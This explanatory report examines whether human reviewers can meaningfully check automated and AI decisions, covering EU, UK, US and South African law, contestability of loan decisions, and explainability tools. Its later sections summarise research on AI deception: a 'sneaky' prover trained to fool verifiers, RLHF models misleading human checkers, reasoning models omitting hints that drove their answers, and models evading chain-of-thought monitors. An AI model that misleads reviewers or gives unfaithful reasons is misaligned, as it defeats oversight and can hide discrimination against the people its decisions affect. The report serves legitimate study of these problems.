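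The fine comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board said on 8 October 2026 that no court had yet given a final decision. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve, still described the fine as under appeal on 4 November. An outcome in Uber's favour would not be unusual. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines.

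The fine is less informative than the Krakow case about how good a reviewer has to be, because the French authority describes a "complete absence of human intervention", which left no human step to assess. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the Dutch authority believes a human review has to be effective and able to change the outcome.

The case suggests that a later appeal can't make an unlawful automated decision lawful. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Under Article 22, an appeal is a safeguard for decisions that an exception already permits, and offering an appeal doesn't create an exception.

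### Tests under other laws

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which operators may make automated decisions. It was still a proposal in August 2026. PPC Land notes that the change would let an operator use a solely automated decision even where a human could have made it, and thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the new text.

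The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that an operator in the UK can now rely on its own legitimate interests to justify an automated decision, if it informs people and lets them contest the decision, including through human review. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data. The firm cautions that the change doesn't mean Uber's process would have been legal in the UK.

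California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test, which businesses must meet from 1 January 2027. Its rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, a business whose employee meets these conditions largely falls outside the rules. Businesses that remain covered must usually let people opt out, but under one exception they can instead offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

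Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". This condition is about the cost of review, while the European tests are about its quality. An operator could argue that paying a person to reconsider thousands of small decisions costs more than the decisions are worth. That argument gets stronger as the system gets cheaper and more accurate, so the duty to provide review could weaken as the capability gap between system and reviewer grows. How much it weakens will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "reasonable".

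The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system's design. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

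Lenders and employers don't have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Passing the test without following the reasoning

The Dutch authority gives the fullest account of what this means in practice. It consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published final guidance that July. The draft mainly concerns employees who intervene before a decision, but the authority considers the same points relevant to review afterwards. The table shows how the draft's main demands, and those of the other rules, apply to a reviewer who cannot follow the system's reasoning.

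| Test | What the rules ask for | Could a reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision, and freedom to use it | Yes |
| Information | All relevant data, including facts the system lacked | Yes, if access is enough |
| Time | Enough for the decision at stake, with no fixed minimum | Yes, though extra time may not help |
| Independence | Little in law; the reviewer may work for the operator | Yes |
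| Competence | Ability to decide the case and a general understanding of the system | Partly; they could explain how it works but miss errors in its reasoning |

A reviewer's formal authority to overrule a system can mean little in practice. When Polish employment offices introduced a profiling algorithm, staff were given a handbook saying that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely changed the algorithm's result. The Dutch draft recommends that operators not punish reviewers for honest mistakes, but says someone should still check the quality of their work.

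A weaker reviewer can contribute most by checking the information behind a decision. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as underperforming for clocking in late, when the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like evidence of fraud. A reviewer can correct both errors without knowing how the algorithm weighs its inputs. But access to more data doesn't always help, because some systems use thousands of data points and, according to the draft, people struggle to take in so many.

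The authority does not set a minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It cites research on content moderators at a large social network who had only a few seconds for each item, which would be too short for almost any serious judgment. Daily targets can similarly leave reviewers too little time. An operator can fix both problems by hiring more people.

Independence is the weakest of the five. Neither Article 22 nor the British act requires a reviewer from outside the operator. The draft gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide for policyholders too often, and it advises against training reviewers to serve the organisation's interests. Reviewers can also lack independence from the system. Someone who first sees a red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" may anchor on it and interpret the rest of the file to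 fit. A more neutral display helps, as does asking reviewers for their own view before they see the output.

The draft's competence requirement comes closest to addressing the difficulty of reviewing a more capable system. Reviewers are expected to have the skills to make the decision and at least a general grasp of how the algorithm reaches its results. They should know which inputs matter most, how changing an input would change the output, and how often the algorithm is wrong. A diligent employee could learn all this and still be unable to assess the system's reasoning in a particular case or tell which of its decisions are wrong.

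Another test in the draft is whether reviewers can recognise when an output is likely to be wrong and can justify accepting or rejecting it. This is much harder to meet. A reviewer can do so when a payslip contradicts the file, but one facing two pages of plausible analysis may have no better justification for accepting the result than the system's past record. That could be a good reason to accept it, but it would be the same reason in every case, so the review would add nothing to the individual decision. The guidance doesn't settle whether such a justification counts.

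The authority recognises that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision. It proposes teams that combine people who know the subject with people who know the technology. This should work well when the necessary knowledge exists but no single employee has all of it. Adding people won't help if none of them can follow the system's reasoning. In the draft, the authority is confident that operators can generally organise meaningful intervention for simple rule-based systems, but it is more cautious about machine learning.

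### What a high rate of agreement means

Regulators and courts can't observe what a reviewer is thinking, so they look at behaviour. The simplest measure is how often reviewers reject the system's output. The final Dutch guidance lists this rate among the things operators should monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The draft treated it only as a starting point for further investigation, and it can justify little more than that.

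If a system is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time. So would an employee who never reads the files but rejects 2% of them at random to appear diligent. In 1,000 decisions, both would reject 20. The perfect reviewer would reject the 20 wrong ones, while the employee would probably catch none of them.

A conscientious reviewer who is right 85% of the time, errs independently of the system and always acts on their own view would agree with the system in only about 84% of cases. Judged by how often the reviewer disagrees, this is the most meaningful of the three reviews, but the break-even calculation showed that it adds far more errors than it fixes. A legal test that rewarded disagreement for its own sake would push reviewers to work this way. The Dutch authority warns against "algorithmic aversion", in which people distrust a system they know to be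 more accurate than they are.

High agreement also doesn't show that the reviewer relied on the system, which is what matters under SCHUFA. A loan officer's decision may agree with a score because both reflect the applicant's lack of income. To measure reliance, an operator can have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the system's output and compare those decisions with ones made after seeing it, as the Wisconsin bail trial did with judges. The draft suggests something similar, along with mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file deserves suspicion.

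Rubber-stamping is easier to detect when the operator deliberately introduces misleading data or false outputs and checks whether reviewers catch them, which the draft calls mystery shopping. If an operator plants 50 wrong decisions, an employee who approves everything will miss all 50, however accurate the real system is. Reviewers who know about the monitoring may become more reluctant to question the algorithm openly, so the authority advises operators to be careful about how they conduct and explain the monitoring.

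Planted errors only test for the faults that someone thought to plant. Testers can easily swap two people's files or add a zero to a debt, and a reviewer who catches these errors has shown a useful skill. Testers find it much harder to plant a subtle mistake in an argument that is otherwise better than anything they could write, because they need to be sure that it is a mistake. A reviewer could therefore catch every swapped file and still be unable to tell when the system had drawn the wrong conclusion from a file that was correct.

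## Challenging the facts, the evidence and the authority behind a decision

A reviewer who can't detect subtle mistakes in an AI system's reasoning can still decide many appeals if they rest on grounds the reviewer can check. The affected person doesn't need to reason better than the system to show that it relied on a wrong fact, lacked a decisive one, or had no authority to decide. Even the country's best model for predicting loan defaults will misjudge an applicant if the file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name.

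In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König formally define the part of this proposal that concerns facts and evidence. They expect people and operators to settle most disputes by negotiation, so they look for arguments that an operator has to accept by its own standards. For example, if a bank says it lends to people who will repay, evidence that a rejected applicant will repay should change its decision, whatever anyone thinks of its lending policy.

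### Three versions of one loan decision

Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is to approve the loan if *y* is 1 and refuse it if *y* is 0. Nobody knows *y* when the bank decides, so the bank relies on features *x*, such as income and debts. A share *p*(*x*) of people with features *x* would repay. The bank chooses a threshold, τ, for how likely repayment must be. The epistemically correct decision is to approve the loan if *p*(*x*) is above τ and refuse it otherwise.

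The bank has only a model's estimate, *p̂*, of the true probability, and a record of the applicant's features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. It actually approves the applicant if *p̂*(*x̃*) is above τ.

Suppose the bank's approval threshold τ is 0.80 and the model estimates an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.74, so the bank refuses her. If the record and the estimate are both right, the refusal is epistemically correct. Yet 74 of every 100 people with her features would repay, and refusing them is normatively incorrect even though it follows the bank's rule. Freiesleben and colleagues regard choosing τ as an ethical decision and leave it to the operator.

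A decision is normatively contestable if it doesn't match *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the person's true features warrant. Two weaker levels also consider cases close to the applicant's. The decision about her is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about her or someone very like her. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if any of its estimates for these cases is wrong, even if all its decisions about them are correct. Neither weaker level is enough to overturn a decision, because most models make errors somewhere.

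### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose the bank's record shows the applicant owing 14,000 euros, but 6,000 euros of that belongs to a stranger with the same name. When the bank enters the correct figure, the estimate rises from 0.74 to 0.83 and the model approves the loan. To challenge an incorrect feature value like this, the applicant has to prove which debts are hers, and the reviewer has to check the proof and rerun the model. Neither needs to know how the model weighs debt. The bank could reject the challenge only by doubting a model it trusts for all its other customers. The formal result assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right features, so such a challenge gets stronger as the model improves.

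Now suppose the record and the estimate of 0.74 are both correct, but the applicant has just signed a contract for a permanent job, and the model has no field for that. Suppose also that of 100 people with her recorded features, 10 have such a contract and 9 of them repay, while 65 of the other 90 repay. The overall repayment rate is still 74%, but it is 90% among people with such a contract. The refusal was therefore right given the recorded features, but it is wrong once the bank considers the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call information like the contract "overruling evidence".

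They justify it with the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, if the models make the best possible use of it. The proof works as stated only when τ is 0.5. At other thresholds, extra evidence can increase the raw number of errors, and the result holds only if each kind of error is weighted as the threshold implies. At 0.80, a bad loan has to count four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

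In practice, nobody has the 90% figure. The bank has never trained a model on job contracts, so the applicant has to argue for how much her contract should matter, and the reviewer has to judge that argument. A weaker reviewer is again at a disadvantage, although weighing one document is easier than reassessing the whole file.

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats its training 100 times and gets 100 models that perform equally well, but 35 would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse her. Whether or not she should get the loan, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random had at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general, the minimum chance of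 error is the smaller of the two shares.

This figure is not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If refusing her is correct, the 35 models that would have approved her are mistaken and the bank's model is not. A 35 to 65 split is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weak reason to reverse the decision. If 65 of the models had approved her, the bank would find it much harder to explain why she should be refused because of an unlucky random number.

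To use these kinds of evidence, people would need to see their own record, test the model with a limited number of other inputs, submit new information and learn how much comparable models disagree about their case. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably gives people these rights already. They concede that operators would face real costs and might expose trade secrets, but they doubt that operators should automate a decision if they can't support the people who contest it.

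### What explanation tools can show

Operators are more likely to offer an automatically generated explanation. Three common kinds are counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. A counterfactual describes a similar case that the model would have decided differently. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case to show which features push the estimate up or down. An Anchor is a set of conditions under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision.

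People can compare these explanations with common sense. In a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, Freiesleben and colleagues found someone whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. The model is clearly flawed, but that doesn't establish that the applicant should have got the loan, since it may have been right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. The researchers had let the model overfit its training data. It judged 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, so such absurd results may be rarer in a competent system.

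An invented example shows why the problem is general. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and τ is 0.5. The correct rule is to approve everyone above 0.5. The bank's model is badly wrong. Its estimate rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily back to 0 as the score reaches 1, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75.

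- An applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that she would have been successful at 0.26. She objects that people so alike should get the same answer. She is right, but the correct answer for both is a refusal, so the error is in the other person's approval.
- For an applicant at 0.60, LIME shows that a higher score lowers the estimate, which is backwards. But the model approves him, as it should, and it decides correctly about everyone within 0.1 of him.
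- For an applicant at 0.55, the Anchor is that any score between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to approval. This conflicts with the sound rule that scores below 0.5 justify refusal. The model is therefore wrong about someone at 0.49, but right about him.

In each case the person's intuition is correct, but it proves only that there is an error and roughly where it is. Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old quite differently for good legal reasons, and very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings.

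Huang and Grote make a narrower claim for counterfactuals. It is compatible with this result because they ask only for enough evidence to start a review. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns from a counterfactual that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to identify which of his private facts matters, and his diagnosis is the overruling evidence.

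Counterfactuals are most powerful in discrimination cases like the Finnish one, where the decision was faulty because it depended on the applicant's sex. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical challenges like these aside, so their result doesn't count against using counterfactuals in such cases.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of any one decision, and an operator can disclose a harmless one. A model might also reject someone whom it would have accepted only if both race and sex had been different, so testing each separately would miss the problem. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. For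 simple mistakes in a record, they prefer to show people the record and ask whether it is right, which takes far fewer resources.

### Whether the system was entitled to decide

A person can also accept every fact and argue that the decision wasn't the system's to make. The statute may give the power to a named official, with no provision for software. The operator may have approved one version of a model and used another. The system may have applied a rule that differs from the one the operator published. A reviewer can settle such disputes by comparing documents, such as the statute, the approval record, the system's logs and the published policy. If a bank's risk committee approved one version in March and the log shows that a later version refused a loan in June, the reviewer can see the fault without understanding either version.

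Arguments about delegation don't always help the affected person. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to release him from interest on his tax debt. Most of the appeal judges ruled against him, holding that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had reached a conclusion about the interest.

In *Lumba* (2011), Britain's Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners under an unpublished rule. The published policy favoured releasing them while the Home Office arranged their deportation, but in secret it detained nearly all of them. The court awarded the two men who sued only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy too.

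South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about adoption guidelines that social workers had followed. According to allAfrica's *Mothers Win Case Against 'Cultural' Adoption Guidelines*, the guidelines were unlawful because they added requirements that weren't in the Children's Act. Humans made the decisions in both cases, but a court could ask the same question about a rule built into software.

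Courts have long reviewed agencies whose staff know far more than the judges do. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would not leak into the environment. It held that courts should be at their most deferential towards scientific predictions of this kind, and it upheld the rule. About two weeks later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the same court ruled against the road safety agency for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. It found that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and it sent the matter back without deciding whether airbags were worth the money.

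This is legality review, and it can work no matter how much more capable the system is than its reviewers. But the judges in *State Farm* could see what the agency had overlooked because the agency had to publish its reasons. If a system gives no reasons, or gives reasons that didn't determine its decision, a court has much less to check. Winning on legality may also change nothing for the person who brought the case, as in *Lumba*.

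### The South African grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults who can't support themselves. It pays 370 rand a month. The social security agency checks each application against government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks banks how much money the applicant has received. Anyone with more than 624 rand of income or financial support in a month doesn't qualify. These checks are simple, and nothing suggests that they identify poverty better than an official could.

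Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains that the checks could count any deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Some of the databases were also out of date. Two campaigning organisations took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. They cited a 2021 research report estimating that old employment data led the agency to reject 35% of eligible people. The judge recorded this estimate as part of their argument but didn't rule on its accuracy. The National Treasury replied that no other method could prove people's income as reliably, and that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal.

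That appeal was very limited because the regulations barred people from submitting evidence or information they hadn't provided when they applied. Someone refused because of a loan from a cousin could ask an independent tribunal to review the decision, but couldn't show it the messages in which the cousin asked for the money back. The rule excluded new evidence, which gives a less capable reviewer the best chance of improving on the system's decision. During the case, the government conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with new evidence.

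In January 2025, Twala (2025) ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, striking down the ban on new evidence and the provisions for database checks and bank verification. He also held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments to which a person has a legal right. Under these definitions, the cousin's loan doesn't count. The bank's figure was accurate, but the agency had applied the wrong test to it. The court could correct this error for every applicant at once without assessing anyone's needs.

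Twala also held that the minister of finance, who has to agree to the spending, has no authority to tell the minister of social development which rules to make in order to reduce the number of recipients. He declined to design a better system and ordered the government to produce plans. A further order in April, Twala (2025), varied the judgment under a rule that lets courts correct ambiguities, obvious errors and omissions.

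The government appealed the High Court's order, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges asked whether online-only applications unfairly exclude people without phones or internet access, and the government warned that the order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The court reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled on 25 November, when the department said it could not finalise its policy on basic income support until the ruling.

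### Where these challenges stop working

The loan applicant could correct her debts because the bank's record had a field for them. A system that reads letters, emails and case notes may have no such field. For example, a benefits system might wrongly conclude that a partner is supporting a claimant, based on small hints in forty of her messages, none of which contains a false statement. She can't correct a value and rerun the system, because the mistake is in the inference.

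She may still be able to disprove the conclusion itself, for example with a tenancy agreement that shows she lives alone. That is much harder if the system has concluded that she is "unreliable", because no document could settle that. An operator could make the system list its factual findings first and then decide from that list alone, so that people could contest each finding. This would help only if the list determined the decision.

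Errors in the goal are even harder to challenge. Suppose a hospital uses predicted costs as a proxy for need when it offers extra care. A seriously ill patient who could never afford to see a doctor has low past costs. Her record is accurate. A new diagnosis may do little to change the forecast if she still can't afford treatment, and 100 retrained models might all predict low costs for her. None of the three kinds of evidence helps her, because the model predicts her costs correctly and the error is in using costs to measure need.

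A court can review such an error if the law sets the goal. The South African regulations made eligibility depend on income, so a judge could rule that total deposits were the wrong measure. A private lender mostly chooses its own goal, so an applicant who thinks the lender is predicting the wrong thing may have no legal ground to challenge it.

Predictive multiplicity should become less common as models improve. When two models give different yes-or-no answers about the same person, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 15% of the time can disagree about up to 30% of people. If each is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 4%. Freiesleben and colleagues don't measure how much disagreement remains in practice.

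The disagreements that remain are useful. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 400 of 20,000 decisions wrong, and they disagree about 300 people. Because they make the same number of mistakes, each must be wrong about 150 of those 300. A reviewer who is right more than half the time on these cases would reduce errors by deciding them again. However, both models would be wrong about the same 250 other people, and comparing the models would not identify any of them.

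In lending, the models may come to agree without the refusals becoming any fairer to people who would have repaid. Repayment depends partly on luck, so even a perfect model can only estimate its probability. If every model correctly estimated the applicant's probability of repaying at 0.74, they would all refuse her, and the bank would still be turning away people like her, 74 in every 100 of whom would have repaid.

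## Limiting high-stakes decisions to reasons people can check

If a benefits system infers from forty messages that a claimant has a partner, the reviewer has no single fact to correct. An operator can prevent this by restricting the system to legible grounds, meaning reasons that a human reviewer can check and that really determine the decision. There are four main ways to do it:

- an interpretable model, simple enough to read, makes the decision;
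- a stronger model proposes a decision, which stands only if reasons from a closed list support it;
- a stronger model finds the evidence, and a human or a fixed rule decides;
- developers train a stronger model to write reasoning that a weaker checker can verify.

### Models simple enough to read

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the Dutch data protection authority's simple example of an interpretable model. The model prices a house in Groningen at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre, so an 80-square-metre house costs 500,000. Anyone can redo the sum, because the model has few factors and each extra metre adds the same amount.

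Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first. If the two always agreed, the operator could throw away the black box and use the explanation. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for 10% of people, and nobody can tell which people those are.

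Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as age and previous convictions, she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. One of her examples, a list of three rules, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score that Wisconsin's courts allowed in sentencing. A defendant can see from the list that it uses sex, whereas the Finnish loan applicant had to go to a tribunal to establish that the loan decision did.

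Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that when many models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. The argument is plausible for bail and credit data, but it isn't a proof, and it is weaker where one complex model clearly outperforms the rest. She would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

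A reviewer of an interpretable model sees the whole rule and can rerun it with corrected facts. The rule may still be bad, like South Africa's test of bank deposits, and people who know a threshold can arrange their affairs around it. The Dutch authority doesn't consider a very large set of rules or a large decision tree easy to explain. The greatest limitation is the kind of evidence such models can use. Rudin's strongest results come from data in tables, and no short list of rules can process a medical report.

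### A closed list of reasons

An operator can have a strong model read medical reports and still limit refusals to a fixed list of reasons, such as income above the limit or residence abroad. American lenders already give rejected applicants short statements like these, because federal law entitles applicants to the specific reasons. The reviewer sees the reason, the documents that support it and the rule that makes it sufficient for refusal, and doesn't need to know how the model found it.

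The stated reason for a refusal may be true without being its cause. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claimants filed a form late, and that the rules allow a refusal for lateness but don't require one. The model refuses 60 of the 300, nearly all of them from one poor district, and truthfully gives lateness as the reason each time. A reviewer who opens a single file will find nothing wrong. Reviewers can see the pattern only by comparing the refused claimants with the 240 late claimants the model approved.

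The operator could make lateness count against everyone or no one, so that the model has no discretion to misuse. But that also rules out making an exception for a claimant who was late because she was in hospital. The operator could add a list of accepted excuses, and then a list of exceptions to those, until the system resembles an ordinary rulebook applied by a very capable model.

### A strong model that only finds evidence

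In a disability claim, a strong model might search 900 pages of medical records and return eleven passages about how far the claimant can walk, each with a page number. An official or a fixed rule then applies the legal test. On appeal, the reviewer can check the eleven passages in minutes, whereas reading the whole file would take days.

Checking what the model left out is much harder. If it omits a twelfth passage, which records that the claimant needed a wheelchair by June, the official will base a reasonable decision on a misleading selection. The claimant is often the best safeguard because she knows about the wheelchair, but she has to see the selection while she can still add to it. The operator can also plant relevant passages in old files and count how many the model finds.

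Reviewers can also mistake conclusions such as "exaggerates her symptoms" for evidence. If the model's findings determine the outcome of nearly every case, the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the model's output may itself count as the decision, even if a person signs the letter.

### Training a model to write checkable reasoning

The most ambitious design lets the strong model decide, after training it to justify its answers in a form that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They trained models in three roles over repeated rounds:

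- a small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct;
- a "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted;
- a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

Each round exposed the verifier to new convincing mistakes, so it became harder to mislead. The helpful prover then had to write solutions that this stricter verifier could recognise as correct.

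During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier more robust. People with little time to check also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the checkers in training were small models. But they became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky prover's solutions. Because the same process produced both provers, a reviewer reading a single argument has to trust that the operator deployed the helpful one.

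Training for checkability also produced a smaller gain in accuracy, about half that from training for correct answers alone. Training for correct answers alone gave the most accurate model, but people made nearly twice as many errors when they checked its heavily optimised solutions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the risk of the more common method, which rewards answers that people approve of. After a model was trained this way, people checking its answers about a long text accepted wrong ones about 24 percentage points more often, although the model had not become better at the task.

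A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), proposes training one model purely for accuracy, then training a second to rewrite the first model's solutions in checkable form without changing the answers. This is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy, but the reviewer then reads an argument that the second model wrote after the first had produced the answer.

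That may not matter in mathematics, where the soundness of a proof doesn't depend on how someone found it. Benefit decisions differ in two ways. The training needs an answer key, which most benefit claims don't have. Mathematics problems also have one right answer, so a valid derivation of it rules out the others. When a decision is discretionary, a model might write a checkable argument for refusing a claim and an equally checkable one for approving it.

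### Whether the stated reasons produced the decision

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. The refusals that cited lateness gave an accurate but unfaithful explanation. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to show how they decide, so researchers have tested how faithful that reasoning is.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned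 it, so a reviewer shouldn't take detail as a sign of candour.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied a similar test to 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from about 40% to 90%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three ways of judging the same written reasoning and found overall rates from about 70% to 83%, depending on the method.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes both times and justified both answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini showed this inconsistency in 13% of question pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A model can therefore look unfaithful on one test and almost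 perfect on another, and nobody has run either test on a working benefits system. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives some reason for optimism. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but when a task is too hard to do without written steps, those steps have to contain the work. The researchers found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks.

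An operator can have a separate program, which never sees the file, make the decision from the model's list of findings. The decision then depends only on that list, although the model could still slant the findings. The operator can also run the hint test on its own system by adding a foreign-sounding name to a file and checking whether the result changes and whether the reasons mention the name.

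Human officials also give unfaithful reasons, and courts usually accept their decisions if the stated reasons are lawful and sufficient. The same standard is reasonable for AI systems where the law dictates the result. If income above the limit always means refusal, it hardly matters what first led the model to single out the claimant. Where the decision-maker has a choice, as with the late forms, unfaithful reasons can hide discrimination. Officials' prejudices vary, but an AI system that makes every decision in the country would repeat the same hidden preference everywhere.

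### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. The agency resisted explaining its logic, which it said was a trade secret.

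The dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February ruling, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The agency must describe the procedures and principles it actually applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *Europe's Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision-Making "Procedures and Principles"* (2025). A complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. An operator that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

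The word "actually" makes this partly a requirement that the explanation be faithful. A plausible story made up after the decision should fail it, if anyone can tell that it was made up. The ruling also means that an interpretable model doesn't satisfy the law by itself, because someone still has to explain the formula in words.

The Dutch authority applied the ruling in draft guidelines published on 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), anyone who asks about a decision should learn which personal data the system used, how much each factor counted in their case and what intermediate scores the system produced. The authority cites a court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too vague for an explanation.

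The draft is strict about opaque models, whose outputs no available technique can trace back to their inputs. PPC Land reports the authority's view that there seems to be no way to explain such models well enough for automated decisions, and that operators must determine before they start whether they can meet their duty. A language model's own explanation doesn't count. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the addition justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it. Large neural networks are among the opaque models, and operators that use them are unlikely to meet their obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026).

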